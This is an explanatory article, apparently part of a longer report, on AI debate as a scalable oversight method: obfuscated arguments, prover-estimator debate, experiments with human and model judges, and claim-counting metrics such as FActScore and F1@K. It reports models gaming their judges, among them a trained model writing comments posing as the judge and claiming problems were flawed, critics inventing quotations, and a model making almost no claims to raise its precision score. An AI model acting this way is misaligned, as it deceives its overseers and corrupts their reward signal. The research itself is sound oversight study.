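Irving and his co-authors give the example of choosing a holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. Neither lists everything about Alaska and Bali. Each statement answers the one before it, and a debater who switches to Hawaii halfway through loses. The debate therefore follows a single path through a vast tree of possible arguments and replies. Similarly, a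 novice at the board game Go can't judge a professional's move, but can watch two professionals finish the game and count the score.

The debate proposal depends on it being "harder to lie than to refute a lie", which is nearly the opposite of Brandolini's adage. The hope is that an honest debater needs to expose only one flaw and can point the judge directly to it.

Counting prime numbers shows how much reading this could save. Suppose Alice claims that there are 37,607,912,019 primes below a trillion, which is one too many. She has to say how many lie in each half of the range. Her two figures must add up to her total, so at least one is wrong. Bob points out a half with a wrong count, Alice splits that half in two, and they repeat this. After *d* rounds the disputed range is $10^{12}/2^d$ numbers long, so 40 rounds bring it down to one number. The judge only has to check whether that number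 is prime.

Irving and colleagues proved that if both debaters play perfectly, a judge who can do only quick calculations can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. A judge who checks a proposed solution without a debate can settle only the problems in NP, whose solutions are quick to check.

But the proof assumes the debaters have unlimited computing power. Bob can name the wrong half only if he knows how many primes it contains. If the range ran up to a 200-digit number, no computer could work out the count, so Alice could give any plausible figure and Bob would have to guess where the error was.

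The experiment in the 2018 paper avoided this difficulty by using a very small game. An image classifier shown six random pixels of a handwritten digit identified the digit correctly 59.4% of the time. When an honest debater and a liar took turns choosing the six pixels, the classifier picked the honest debater's answer 88.9% of the time, though its choice was easier because it was between two digits instead of ten. The debaters could simulate 10,000 continuations before each move, so they played close to perfectly. Debaters arguing about a long report couldn't search so thoroughly.

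### Debates between people

A team at OpenAI tested the idea in 2019 with people standing in for the AI systems. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes debates about puzzles from the book *Thinking Physics*. In one puzzle, an ice cube with a large air bubble inside floats in water, and the question is what happens to the water level when the ice melts. One debater defended the right answer (here, that the level stays the same) and the other defended a wrong one. The team wanted judges who were confused by the physics to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after reading for at most ten minutes.

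Free-form debates didn't work reliably, even with clever, motivated judges who spent about an hour on them. The dishonest debaters dodged questions and steered the discussion away from their weak points. The team therefore made debaters write short, explicit claims and argue about one at a time. Debaters could also ask a stand-in for their opponent what an earlier statement meant. The stand-in, who didn't know how the debate had gone since then, made it harder for the opponent to redefine the statement later.

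These rules helped, but another problem remained. Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, reported in 2020 that a dishonest debater could often make a long argument with a fatal error that neither side could find. Such an *obfuscated argument* works under these conditions:

1. A small number of flawed steps make the whole argument invalid.
2. The argument has so many steps that nobody is likely to find a flaw by checking them at random.
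3. Neither debater knows where the flaws are, so the honest one can say only that each step has a small chance of being wrong.
4. The honest debater's own argument is also long, and the judge has no good reason to believe that the opponent would have found a flaw in it if there were one.

Both debaters may know the conclusion is false. An honest physicist, for example, can know the right answer to a puzzle without knowing which of a hundred statements in someone else's argument is wrong.

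### The factors of RSA-2048

Barnes and Christiano illustrate the problem with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that RSA Laboratories published as a challenge. It is the product of two primes, which nobody had found when Barnes and Christiano wrote. The debate is about whether the number has any prime factors other than itself.

The honest debater says it does. Some tests can quickly show that a number is not prime without finding its factors, and the honest debater presents one, together with a proof that the test works. The dishonest debater says that the number has no factors, picks some number *X*, and makes two claims: no factor is smaller than *X*, and no factor is larger. (Every number that isn't prime has a factor no larger than its square root, so it is simplest to imagine both claims covering only that range.)

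At least one of the claims must be false, but the honest debater doesn't know which. Anyone who could always tell which part of the range held a factor could halve the range about 1,024 times and find the factor, and that is the calculation nobody could do. The honest debater has to guess. If both halves are equally likely at every round, the chance of still being on the false branch after *d* rounds is

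$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^d,$$

or about one in 1,000 after ten rounds. In the count of primes below a trillion, Bob followed the false branch every time because he could work out the right figures.

The dishonest debater can also make the same complaint in return, saying that the proof of the test contains a mistake somewhere. The judge then hears each debater claim that the other's argument contains an error they can't locate.

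If the honest debater can't tell which branch is false, the judge has to check all of them, and debate no longer saves any work. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* gives the example of an AI that solves a problem in 1,000 steps, each of which takes another 1,000 steps to explain in terms a person can check. A debate that follows one branch covers 2,000 steps, but checking every branch takes a million.

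Barnes and Christiano call the example simplistic and don't think it would defeat a real debate. The proof that the test works is fairly short, so if a capable opponent finds no mistake in it, it is probably sound. But nobody expects an opponent to find the factors of a 617-digit number, so failing to find them doesn't show that there are none. An honest debater might well explain this difference to the judge, who could then reject any argument that depends on an unsuccessful search for factors.

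### Physics arguments that look honest

The physics arguments are harder to rule out because they consist of ordinary statements about forces and motion. Barnes and Christiano lay them out as trees, with the wrong answer to the puzzle at the top. Below it are answers to smaller questions, which together are supposed to imply it, and each of those rests on others further down. The argument fails if any answer is wrong or doesn't follow from the ones below it. Nobody can tell from the top which branch contains the mistake, and the researchers saw no easier way to find it than to examine every answer.

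An expert may still sense that something is wrong. In a 2021 interview with the podcast host Daniel Filan, Barnes said that a long argument about mechanics might look fishy to her, because arguments from energy are usually simpler than arguments from forces. In quantum physics, she said, she would have no idea what a reasonable argument looked like. Even a sound hunch is hard to use in a debate, because it comes from having solved many problems that the judge hasn't solved.

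The evidence for this is thin. Barnes told Filan that the team had not robustly shown by experiment that people can make such arguments at will. They had written some, looked them over, and concluded that a debater could get good at making them with practice. She didn't think this should necessarily convince anyone else.

Such arguments may also be harder to construct in other fields. A commenter on *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that the liar has to spread the chance of error thinly over many steps. That is easy with prime factors, but in other subjects a liar might soon run into a contradiction. One reply is that weaker versions of these arguments are common. Someone asked for the best design or plan can give the best one found so far, knowing that more work would probably find a better one.

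Researchers still treat the problem as open in principle. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, lists it as an area of active research. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), Buhl, Pfau and colleagues describe how a developer might one day use debate to argue that an AI system is safe. They assume, among other things, that the debate has rules under which obfuscated arguments don't win, and researchers have since worked on designing such rules.

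### Why the judge can't tell the difference

Whether a long argument is honest or obfuscated, the judge sees a defender who says that a flaw is unlikely and an opponent who says that there must be one somewhere. The only difference is that all the steps the judge checks are right in the honest argument, and almost all are right in the obfuscated one.

Suppose the judge thinks that an argument of 200 steps is equally likely to be sound or to contain exactly one false step. The judge checks 20 steps at random and finds them all right. An argument with one false step would pass this test 90% of the time, so the chance that the argument is sound is now

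$$\frac{0.5 \times 1}{0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0.9} \approx 53\%.$$

After all that reading, the judge knows hardly more than before.

Changing who has the burden of proof doesn't help either. In the 2019 debates, an argument stood unless the opponent could show a flaw, and obfuscated arguments pass that test. If the judge instead rejected any argument whose opponent claimed it had a flaw somewhere, a liar could defeat every long honest argument just by making that claim. If the judge called a draw, a dishonest debater who was about to lose could force one, as Buhl and colleagues note. Barnes told Filan that her team worried about forced draws as much as about dishonest wins, because a method that keeps ending in draws is useless.

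Banning long arguments would remove the obfuscated ones, but also many honest ones. Barnes and Christiano show two honest arguments about the physics puzzles that had reached about 30 questions with less than half of the tree filled in. A mistake in any of many places could have ruined them. To side with the honest debater on the smallest questions, the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of an answer, which is hard for someone who doesn't know physics. If an argument has 30 independent steps that all have to be right, 99% confidence in each gives 74% confidence in the conclusion ($0.99^{30}$), and 96% confidence in each gives only 29%.

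The judge also cannot require debaters to present only the reasoning that convinced them. An expert often reaches an answer by shortcuts learned from experience. To persuade a layperson, the expert has to justify those shortcuts or write out a longer argument without them, so an honest argument may look as contrived as a dishonest one.

Honest people also miss errors in their own long arguments. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, acknowledge that an earlier version of their paper had a mistake in its main theorem, which three of them later found and fixed. A judge can't assume an argument is sound just because its author is honest and capable.

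### Small or robust

Barnes and Christiano conclude that a judge can trust an argument only if a more or less random search would have exposed its flaws. This holds if the argument is small enough for the search to find a single flaw, or robust enough that only many flaws would make it wrong.

Whether an argument counts as "small" depends on how much computing power the debaters have. AI debaters could search an argument that no person has time to read, so debate may still extend what people can check. But if the debaters have enough computing power to search the whole argument, they could also write it out and have a model trained to imitate human judges check every step, without a debate. Barnes and Christiano had hoped debate would do much more, by letting a judge trust arguments that even the AI systems could never write out.

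Brown-Cohen and colleagues give an example of a robust argument. Suppose two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works. It stays true that most studies support the drug even if nearly a sixth of all the studies turn out to be wrong. With 60 studies, 40 favour the drug, and at least ten of those would have to be wrong for it to lose its majority. If ten are wrong, a judge who checks ten of the 40 at random has a 96% chance of finding at least one. If the conclusion instead depended on a chain of 40 steps with one false step, ten random checks would find the false step only 25% of the time.

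A fragile argument can still be correct, but the rules that Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose reject all fragile arguments because a judge can't tell which ones are correct.

### What this means for a limit on claims

A limit on claims helps when it makes the argument short enough to check in full. At four minutes a step, the official has time to check every step of a seven-step argument, and will find a false one even if nobody can say in advance where it is. A 200-step argument would take more than 13 hours.

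An argument with few claims can still be impossible to check. The dishonest argument about RSA-2048 makes only two claims, and no judge can check either of them. An author under a strict limit on claims could also pack a hundred doubtful steps into one sweeping statement.

Other questions have honest answers that can't be short. Suppose a report says that all 30 of a town's wells are clean, and the limit is ten claims. The author can give results for at most ten wells, and an opponent only has to point out that the other 20 are missing. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) analyses such "unfair questions", where one side has to reveal many facts to prove its case and the other only has to avoid helping. The honest side can prove its answer only if the limit is at least as large as the number of facts it needs. The paper also describes misleading arguments that take several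 statements to refute. If each takes three and both sides have 12 statements, refuting four misleading arguments uses all of the honest side's statements.

Much expert knowledge may be like this. Barnes and Christiano think experts can often be justifiably 90% sure of an answer without being able to write out, in a reasonable time, an argument that a layperson could check step by step. They also believe that many important decisions can't rest on arguments small or robust enough to verify.

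A limit can even make an argument less trustworthy by removing spare evidence. If three laboratories independently tested the water and found it safe, the conclusion still has support if one of them made a mistake. An author who has to save space might keep only one of the results. The report would take less time to check, but a single wrong measurement could then invalidate its conclusion.

An honest case may be too long for the debate. Irving and colleagues suggest rewarding a debater who admits that a question is too hard to settle within the limit, provided that the debater can defend this against an opponent who disagrees. The official would then learn that half an hour isn't enough, and could find more time or postpone the decision. But if saying that a question is too hard became the easiest way to win, the systems would stop answering hard questions.

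## Can the rules of a debate keep the judge's work small?

A debate can be far longer than its judge has time to read. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) work out how little of it the judge needs to read. They define the *debate query complexity* of a yes-or-no problem as the smallest number of bits (0s or 1s) of the question and debate combined that a judge must read to be sure of the right verdict. The rules must let the honest debater win whatever the opponent writes. The definition doesn't limit how much the debaters write.

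### Pointing to a single error

Their main tool is *cross-examination*, in which one debater writes out every step of a calculation and the other points to one step that is wrong. Suppose Alice's calculation has a million steps, each of which combines two earlier results by a simple rule such as "write 1 if both are 1, otherwise write 0". Once she has written down all million results, Bob names a step. The judge then does the following:

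1. Read the number of the step that Bob named. This takes 20 bits, which are enough to number 1,048,576 steps.
2. Read Alice's result for that step, which is one bit.
3. Read the two earlier results that the step combines, which takes two more bits.
4. Apply the rule. If Alice's result doesn't follow from the two earlier ones, Bob wins. If it does, Alice wins.

Bob can also win by pointing to the last step if its result contradicts Alice's answer. For a calculation of *s* steps, the judge reads at most

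$$\log_2 s + 3$$

bits, or about 23 for a million steps. Doubling the calculation adds one bit, and a trillion steps need only 43.

Other rules can't do much better on a long question. After reading each bit, the judge can go to one of two places, depending on the bit's value, so a judge who reads ℓ bits can reach fewer than $2^ℓ$ places across all possible debates. If the answer may depend on any bit of a million-bit question, the judge must be able to reach all million bits, which requires reading at least 20. Letting the judge choose places at random would lower that minimum by about three bits at most.

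For a million-bit input, 20 queries is the minimum, although the paper's conclusion gives "around 20 queries" however complex the problem. If settling the question takes $10^{18}$ steps, the formula guarantees only that 63 queries are enough.

A bit also doesn't correspond to a fixed amount of a person's time. In the calculation, anyone can check a step at a glance. In the water report, a step might be "this laboratory's method can detect lead at the legal limit", which could take an official four minutes or a whole afternoon to check. Cross-examination reduces the number of steps the judge has to check to one, but the judge may still be unable to check that step.

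The bound also leaves out the debaters' work. Alice has to write a million results and Bob has to find the false one, and the proof assumes that both have unlimited computing power. A complete search for the factors of RSA-2048 would take far more steps than any computer could write down, so Alice would have to summarise it in a few large claims, and Bob couldn't tell which of them was false. Cross-examination therefore doesn't remove obfuscated arguments, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues list how to handle debaters with limited computing power as an open problem.

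### Writing the whole argument out

In *doubly-efficient debate*, which Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed in 2023, an honest debater can win with a realistic amount of computing instead of an unlimited amount. The debater has to write out the complete argument in steps that a person could judge. A model that writes software, for example, would have to document how and why every piece of the code works, in enough detail to answer any plausible objection in advance.

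The judge may then have to settle only one step. But Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) point out in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* that the debaters' work grows with the whole argument, which they consider infeasible in most cases.

Even the judge's share can be large when human judgments vary. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, restate a version of the rules for this situation. If Bob disputes one of Alice's probabilities, the judge estimates the true value by collecting many independent judgments on the same step. The number needed is

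$$192\,d^2 \log 100, \quad\text{where } d = \lceil 150K \rceil,$$

and *K* measures how strongly the conclusion reacts to small errors in individual judgments. Even with *K* = 1, this comes to about 20 million judgments. The number doesn't depend on the length of the argument, which is the point of the theory. The constants suit the proof, and a practical version could probably use much smaller ones. But the number also grows with the square of *K*, so an argument that is twice as sensitive to small errors needs four times as many judgments.

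### Letting the opponent be unsure

In *prover-estimator debate*, Bob no longer has to know which step is false. Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, describe the rules in plain terms:

1. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into subclaims.
2. Bob, the estimator, gives the probability that each subclaim is true.
3. Alice picks one subclaim and says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right.
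4. That subclaim becomes the new claim, and the process repeats until the claim is small enough for a person to judge.

Alice earns points when she correctly predicts the direction of Bob's errors, and Bob loses the same number. In the 2025 post, the judge also had to decide in every round whether Bob's new probabilities were consistent with his earlier ones. In the July 2026 version of the research paper, Brown-Cohen and colleagues use a rule agreed in advance for this check and ask for human judgment only in the last round.

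Suppose Alice's argument has ten subclaims, exactly one is false, and neither debater knows which. In an ordinary debate Bob would have to guess, but here he can give each subclaim a 90% chance of being true. Whichever subclaim Alice picks is probably true, so Bob's figure is off by only ten percentage points. If she hides an error in the same way at the next level, his figure will be off by about one point. Alice gains almost nothing, because she can't find a probability that is badly wrong.

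The proof shows that Bob can always find probabilities that Alice can't, on average, tell from the truth. He may need more computing power than she has, and the bound on his work includes a factor of $2^{3q}$, where *q* is the number of subclaims in each split. That factor is about 33,000 for five subclaims and a billion for ten. Under these rules, Alice therefore needs to make few claims at a time to limit Bob's work rather than the judge's.

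An honest Alice can be sure of winning only if her argument is *stable*, meaning that small errors in the subclaims don't overturn the conclusion. An argument has stability ρ if the conclusion has at most a ρε chance of being wrong whenever each subclaim has at most an ε chance. For a chain of 30 steps that all have to be right, ρ is 30, so a 1% chance of error in each step could mean a 30% chance of error in the conclusion. Bob could exploit this by lowering every probability a little and then denying the conclusion, so the rules reject unstable arguments.

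Barnes, who had helped identify the problem of obfuscated arguments in 2020, praised the technical work in a comment on the post. But she didn't think it should be a "substantial update" on whether such arguments are a problem for methods that split claims into smaller ones. She argued that a judge could already avoid being fooled by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated, and that the difficulty had always been accepting the honest arguments among those.

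Irving agreed with her, and Brown-Cohen and Irving say in the post that they haven't resolved whether most questions have stable arguments in practice. They prove that a stable argument exists when enough independent evidence supports the truth. Someone still has to decide whether the evidence is independent, which may be hard if, for example, three water tests used the same faulty instrument. Barnes thought the honest debaters in her team's physics experiments could plausibly have done better with more independent lines of evidence.

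Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, made an early attempt to train models in this way. They trained two copies of a small, one-billion-parameter Llama model to debate answers to questions about long passages. One copy played the prover and the other the estimator, while larger models judged the final subclaims. The debates consistently failed to bring out truthful reasoning. The models exploited weaknesses in the estimator or settled into uninformative routines.

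Guan and Hou attribute this to a mismatch between the game's incentives and the behavior training produces, and argue that scale alone doesn't explain it. But the estimator sometimes failed to write a valid probability even in debates without any training, so a larger model would be a fairer test.

### How much depends on one claim

Li and colleagues propose simpler rules for the same class of arguments. Alice again splits her claim into subclaims and says which are true. Bob then either shows that her argument is too sensitive to single errors, in which case she loses at once, or picks a subclaim at random for further debate. He needs to understand how the argument fits together but doesn't need to know which subclaims are false.

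Their example is similar to the one about drug studies. A claim counts as true if a majority of 99 published papers are correct and support it. If Alice says that 66 papers meet this test and the claim is false, she must be wrong about at least 17 of them. One random check among the 66 has about a one in four chance of finding an error. Seven checks, as many as the official with the water report has time for, have an 89% chance of finding at least one.

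Now suppose Alice says that 50 of the 99 papers support the claim. A single error would overturn the majority, and Bob can be sure of finding it only by checking all 50. Seven random checks would find it 14% of the time.

The measure behind this is *fractional block sensitivity*. Imagine that Bob can check one claim, chosen at random with whatever odds he likes. He sets the odds to get the best guaranteed chance of landing on a false claim, no matter which set of errors has overturned the conclusion. The fractional block sensitivity is 1 divided by that chance. It equals the stability number ρ from prover-estimator debate. The last two rows below apply the same definition to other arguments:

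| Argument | Errors needed to overturn it | Chance that one check finds an error | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66 of 99 papers support the claim, majority decides | 17 | 26% | 3.9 |
| 50 of 99 papers support the claim, majority decides | 1 | 2% | 50 |
| 666 of 999 papers support the claim, majority decides | 167 | 25% | 4.0 |
| Chain of seven steps, all of which must be right | 1 | 14% | 7 |

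The savings multiply when an argument has several levels. Suppose Alice splits a claim into 99 subclaims, then splits each subclaim the same way for two more levels, which gives $99^3 = 970{,}299$ claims at the bottom. If the sensitivity is 4 at every level, a debate that follows one random path has at least a 1 in $4^3 = 64$ chance of ending at a false claim. Ignoring constants, the work therefore scales with 64 rather than 970,299.

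The constants still matter to a judge. Bob would need about 190 such debates, each ending in one human judgment, to have a 95% chance of catching a false conclusion. At four minutes a judgment, that is nearly 13 hours, which is far less than the 31 or so working years needed to check every claim at the bottom, but still far more than half an hour.

Li and colleagues also prove that no other rules can do much better on such an argument, as long as they treat human judgment as a *black box*. This means that the rules can ask for a person's verdict on a question but can't make use of how the person reached it. If every split has a sensitivity of at least ρ, there are *d* levels, and all the bottom questions are different, then a method with an error rate of at most ε needs at least

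$$(1-2\varepsilon)\,\rho^d$$

judgments. With ρ = 4, three levels and a 5% error rate, that is 58. Better rules would have to open the black box, for instance by working from a description of how people judge, which Li and colleagues consider implausible. They also wonder whether rules could make more use of Bob's ability to solve the same problems as Alice.

The number of levels in an argument can matter more than the sensitivity at each level. The dishonest argument about RSA-2048 has a sensitivity of only 2 at each split, but so many levels that a random path will almost certainly miss the false claim.

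This complicates limiting the number of claims a model makes. If an author cites 999 papers instead of 99, and two-thirds still support the conclusion, the reviewer needs about the same number of random checks. If only 50 of the 99 papers support the conclusion, instead of 66, the author makes fewer positive claims but the reviewer needs about 13 times as many checks. A limit meant to keep checking manageable would therefore have to depend on how strongly the conclusion relies on each claim, as well as on the number of claims.

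This kind of sampling protects the conclusion but doesn't ensure that each claim is right. Up to 16 of the 66 papers could be wrong without changing the majority, so a reader who relies on a single paper could be relying on a wrong one. The judge also has to accept the rule that connects the claims to the conclusion. If journals publish mainly positive results, most papers may support a false claim.

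### One critique may be enough

Experiments on debate mostly use much simpler rules. One model proposes an answer, another criticises it, and a weaker model judges whether the answer is right. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested five pairs of debater and judge on programming problems and visual logic puzzles. It compared debate with *consultancy*, in which one model argues for its own answer unopposed.

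With three of the five pairs, debate raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points on a measure that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers. Nearly all of the gain came from the critic's opening message. When the debaters also exchanged rebuttals, these judges reached the same verdict 94 to 99% of the time, so a judge in this setting could read only the opening critique.

The two remaining pairs gained nothing. Their critics were no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judges did less of their own checking once they had a critique to read. One judge, gpt-oss-20B, had checked the answer in 67–82% of its correct verdicts under consultancy, but in only 16–31% under debate. It tended to summarise the critique instead of testing it. A critique can therefore reduce a judge's work by replacing the check it was supposed to guide.

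A later post from the same team, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), adds a test on mathematics and concludes that debate helps when the judge is above a certain level of ability.

### What happens without a word limit

Elasky and colleagues used models that had already been trained. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model on competition-style mathematics, with a weaker Gemini model as the judge. In the comparison runs, the model wrote a solution and received a reward if the judge accepted it. In the debate runs, the same model also played a critic, which received a reward if the judge rejected the solution.

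Without a critic, the model learned to fool the judge. It claimed that problems were flawed, used authoritative language and wrote comments as if it were the judge. By 60% of the way through training, nearly every solution contained such comments. The judge's own written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. The model's rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell.

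Accuracy peaked at 74.7% with a critic and 72.6% without one, and it held up much better with the critic as training continued. Training directly on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between training without a critic and training on the answers. The more stable accuracy may be more useful than the two extra points, because developers without an answer key can't tell when to stop training.

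These gains depended on limiting the length of the critiques. In preliminary runs without a limit, the critiques grew much longer and the critic won on almost every problem by exploiting the judge's preference for long text. Limits of 50, 100 and 150 words all prevented this, with similar peak accuracy, but at 150 words the critic became more aggressive, used bold text and occasionally dominated. Kenton and colleagues note that a short limit can also keep a critic from explaining a subtle error properly.

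This is some of the most direct evidence that limiting text can protect a judge during training. But the limit applied only to critiques and rebuttals, not to the solutions, and it restricted the number of words rather than the number of claims.

Kenton and colleagues also tried to make solutions easier to check in runs without a critic. They had the model write numbered steps, each with a character limit, so that the judge could assess them one at a time. Accuracy peaked lower than with ordinary solutions and then fell faster. They suspect that following the format left the model with less capacity for mathematics.

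### When a longer debate helps

A weaker judge may need to read more. Kenton and colleagues weakened their judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words. The critic then learned to invent quotations from the solution or falsely claim that the other side had misread the problem, and the judge often believed it. Letting the solution's author answer the critique improved both the verdicts and the model's accuracy, which nearly matched the accuracy reached with the ordinary judge and a critique alone. The extra round had made no difference with the ordinary judge.

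The research group Arcadia Alignment studied the same question without training a model. For each of 28 problems in programming, logic and formal proof, a model wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique. The researchers picked the solutions that scored best with a weak judge, because this selection imitates some of the pressure of training.

On the programming problems, selecting for the judge's approval alone made the chosen solutions less accurate. Adding a critique removed this effect, and adding a rebuttal raised accuracy further. The rebuttal also helped on the logic puzzles but hurt on formal proofs. Picking the most effective critiques instead of ordinary ones made no clear difference.

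Because debate also produces more text, the researchers compared it with giving the model an equivalent amount of extra thinking. Debate still did better on programming and logic, but not on proofs. The debaters accounted for almost all of the cost, at about $500 per problem, compared with $3 for the judge. Debate is supposed to divide the work this way, though the judge here was a model and there were only 28 problems.

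### Debates with human judges

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest of these experiments with people. It involved 507 people and covered ten little-known developments in science and technology. Each person chose between two statements, one true and one false, and some then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. Each side had three turns of at most 100 words, so a debate took perhaps three minutes to read.

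Accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it, compared with about 50% for guessing. The researchers had balanced the groups so that about half of the people in each started with a mistaken belief about the general topic. With a single AI adviser, which argued for the true statement in some sessions and the false one in others, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. Each group had fewer than 100 people, and the difference between their final scores could be due to chance.

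Three minutes is little work for a judge, but 57.6% is far below the 90% that Barnes's team wanted from judges who read for up to ten minutes. All the debates had the same word limit, so the experiment can't show whether people would have done better with longer debates or nearly as well with shorter ones.

Adding judges helped more than adding discussion. Combining several people's answers in a vote weighted by confidence raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. When groups talked for three to ten minutes after reading the debate, their accuracy barely changed, from 63.0% to 62.2%.

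Judges' confidence could also help decide which verdicts need further review. When people rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100 after a debate, they were right 75% of the time, but only 28% of judgments were that confident.

Replacing the human judges with AI would save people's time, but the results were mixed. After reading the debates, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while the accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%, slightly worse than guessing.

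## How are claim counts and checkability measured?

The length limits in these debates applied to words, which a program can count. To limit claims instead, someone has to decide where one claim ends and the next begins.

Wanner, Ebner and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition*, illustrate the difficulty with a sentence that is partly false:

> Charles Babbage was a French mathematician, philosopher, and food critic.

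Babbage, who designed early mechanical computers, was an English mathematician and philosopher. Two reasonable ways to split the sentence give different counts and different scores:

| | Coarser split | Finer split |
|---|---|---|
| True claims | He was a philosopher | He was a mathematician; he was a philosopher |
| False claims | He was a French mathematician; he was a food critic | He was French; he was a food critic |
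| Number of claims | 3 | 4 |
| Share true | 33% | 50% |

If the splitter also keeps "philosopher and food critic" together, there are only two claims, both false, and the score is zero. The checking work barely changes, because one encyclopedia article is enough to check every claim in any of the lists. The choice of splitter therefore affects the number of claims much more than the work of checking them.

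The counts vary just as much for longer texts. Wanner and colleagues ran six splitting methods on the same biographies from 12 language models. The average biography yielded 20.0 to 42.3 claims that its text actually made, depending on the method. Under a limit of 30 claims, the average biography would therefore pass with one method and fail with another. Two methods that used the same worked examples but different instructions both found about 32 claims, so the examples probably matter more than the wording of the instructions.

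### FActScore, SAFE and VeriScore

Current practice grew out of a test of biographies. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, had a language model split each biography into short statements, which people or another model then checked against Wikipedia. The score is the factual precision,

$$P = \frac{S}{n},$$

where *n* is the number of claims and *S* is the number that the source supports. Human checking cost $4 per biography, and the three models they tested averaged 26 to 41 claims. One sentence about the television work of the singer Ylona Garcia became eight claims, including "ASAP is a TV show". The annotators who corrected the model's lists merged claims in 34% of cases and split them further in 18%, so they more often wanted a coarser list.

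Two models can have similar precision even though their answers take very different amounts of time to check. In one test, GPT-4 and ChatGPT had about the same precision, but GPT-4's biographies averaged 61 claims and ChatGPT's averaged 37. At three minutes a claim, a person would need about three hours to check one of GPT-4's biographies and less than two for one of ChatGPT's. Min and colleagues recommend reporting the average number of claims alongside the precision score.

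A model can also get a higher precision score by making very few claims. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) compared an open model with five versions they had trained to be more accurate. One version answered requests for biographies with a single short sentence, averaging 0.6 claims, and had the highest precision of the six models, at 37%.

SAFE, a checker that researchers at Google introduced in 2024, extended the method beyond biographies. It rewrites each claim so that it makes sense on its own, discards irrelevant claims, and runs several Google searches for each remaining one. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) found in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* that SAFE took nearly 29 minutes and cost 49 cents per answer when it handled claims one after another. SAFE agreed with the majority of three human judges on 84%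 of 786 claims. Their own checker looks in Wikipedia first and searches the web only for claims it can't confirm there. It took seven minutes and cost 7 cents per answer, and it agreed with the judges on 89% of the claims.

Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) objected in *VERISCORE* that SAFE splits text too finely. SAFE extracted four overlapping claims from a passage about Longwood House, Napoleon's home in exile: that the house is a place, a Napoleonic museum, one of the best such museums, and one of the best in the world. VeriScore extracts only claims that somebody could plausibly prove or disprove, and ignores advice, opinions and fiction. Human judges preferred its lists of claims to SAFE's 93% of the time.

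A particular reviewer may be unable to check a claim that VeriScore counts as verifiable. When people compared 320 of these claims with search results, they found that the results supported 55%, contradicted 3%, and did not settle the other 42%. VeriScore counts both contradicted and unsettled claims as unsupported, so a low score may mean that an answer is hard to check rather than wrong.

Most research on long answers still follows the same three steps of splitting, searching and checking, according to *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* (2026). The paper objects that a flat list of separate claims can't represent order or grouping. For example, a history of a war could get every battle right but put them in the wrong order. VeriScore is still in use, now with newer models. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) runs it on GPT-5. Researchers can now also test the splitting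 step separately with FastFact-Bench, a set of 400 long answers. People have corrected the lists of claims in this set and judged whether the claims are true, according to *ElementCheck* (2026).

### Why K is not a limit

Song and colleagues took their scoring formula, F1@K, from SAFE. It combines precision with a measure of completeness, called recall:

$$R_K = \min\left(1, \frac{S}{K}\right), \qquad F_1@K = \frac{2\,P\,R_K}{P + R_K}.$$

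*K* is the number of supported facts that a reader wants, so an answer with *K* or more supported claims has full recall. The formula takes the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is close to the lower of the two when they differ a lot. An answer with no supported claims scores zero.

Suppose the official could choose between a short version of the water report, the original with its two false claims, and a version three times as long with the same error rate. At four minutes a claim, the results are:

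| Version | Claims | Supported | F1@20 | F1@7 | Minutes to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 7 | 7 | 0.52 | 1.00 | 28 |
| Original | 24 | 22 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 96 |
| Long | 72 | 66 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 288 |

With *K* set to 20, the short version, which is the only one the official has time to check, scores by far the lowest. With *K* set to 7, the number of claims the official can check in half an hour, the short version comes out ahead, but the long version still scores 0.96 even though it takes nearly five hours to check. The formula caps the credit for completeness at *K* claims but doesn't penalize a model for making more.

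Extra true claims can even raise the score after that point, because they lower the share of claims that are wrong. If the author added 24 true claims to the original report, precision would rise from 92% to 96% and F1@20 from 0.96 to 0.98, but the reviewer would have twice as many claims to check. *The CitizenQuery Benchmark* (2026), which tests answers to questions about public services, warns that a model could inflate a plain accuracy score by repeating one correct fact. Amatya and colleagues point out that VeriScore also gives credit for repeated claims, so F1@K doesn't fully prevent this inflation.

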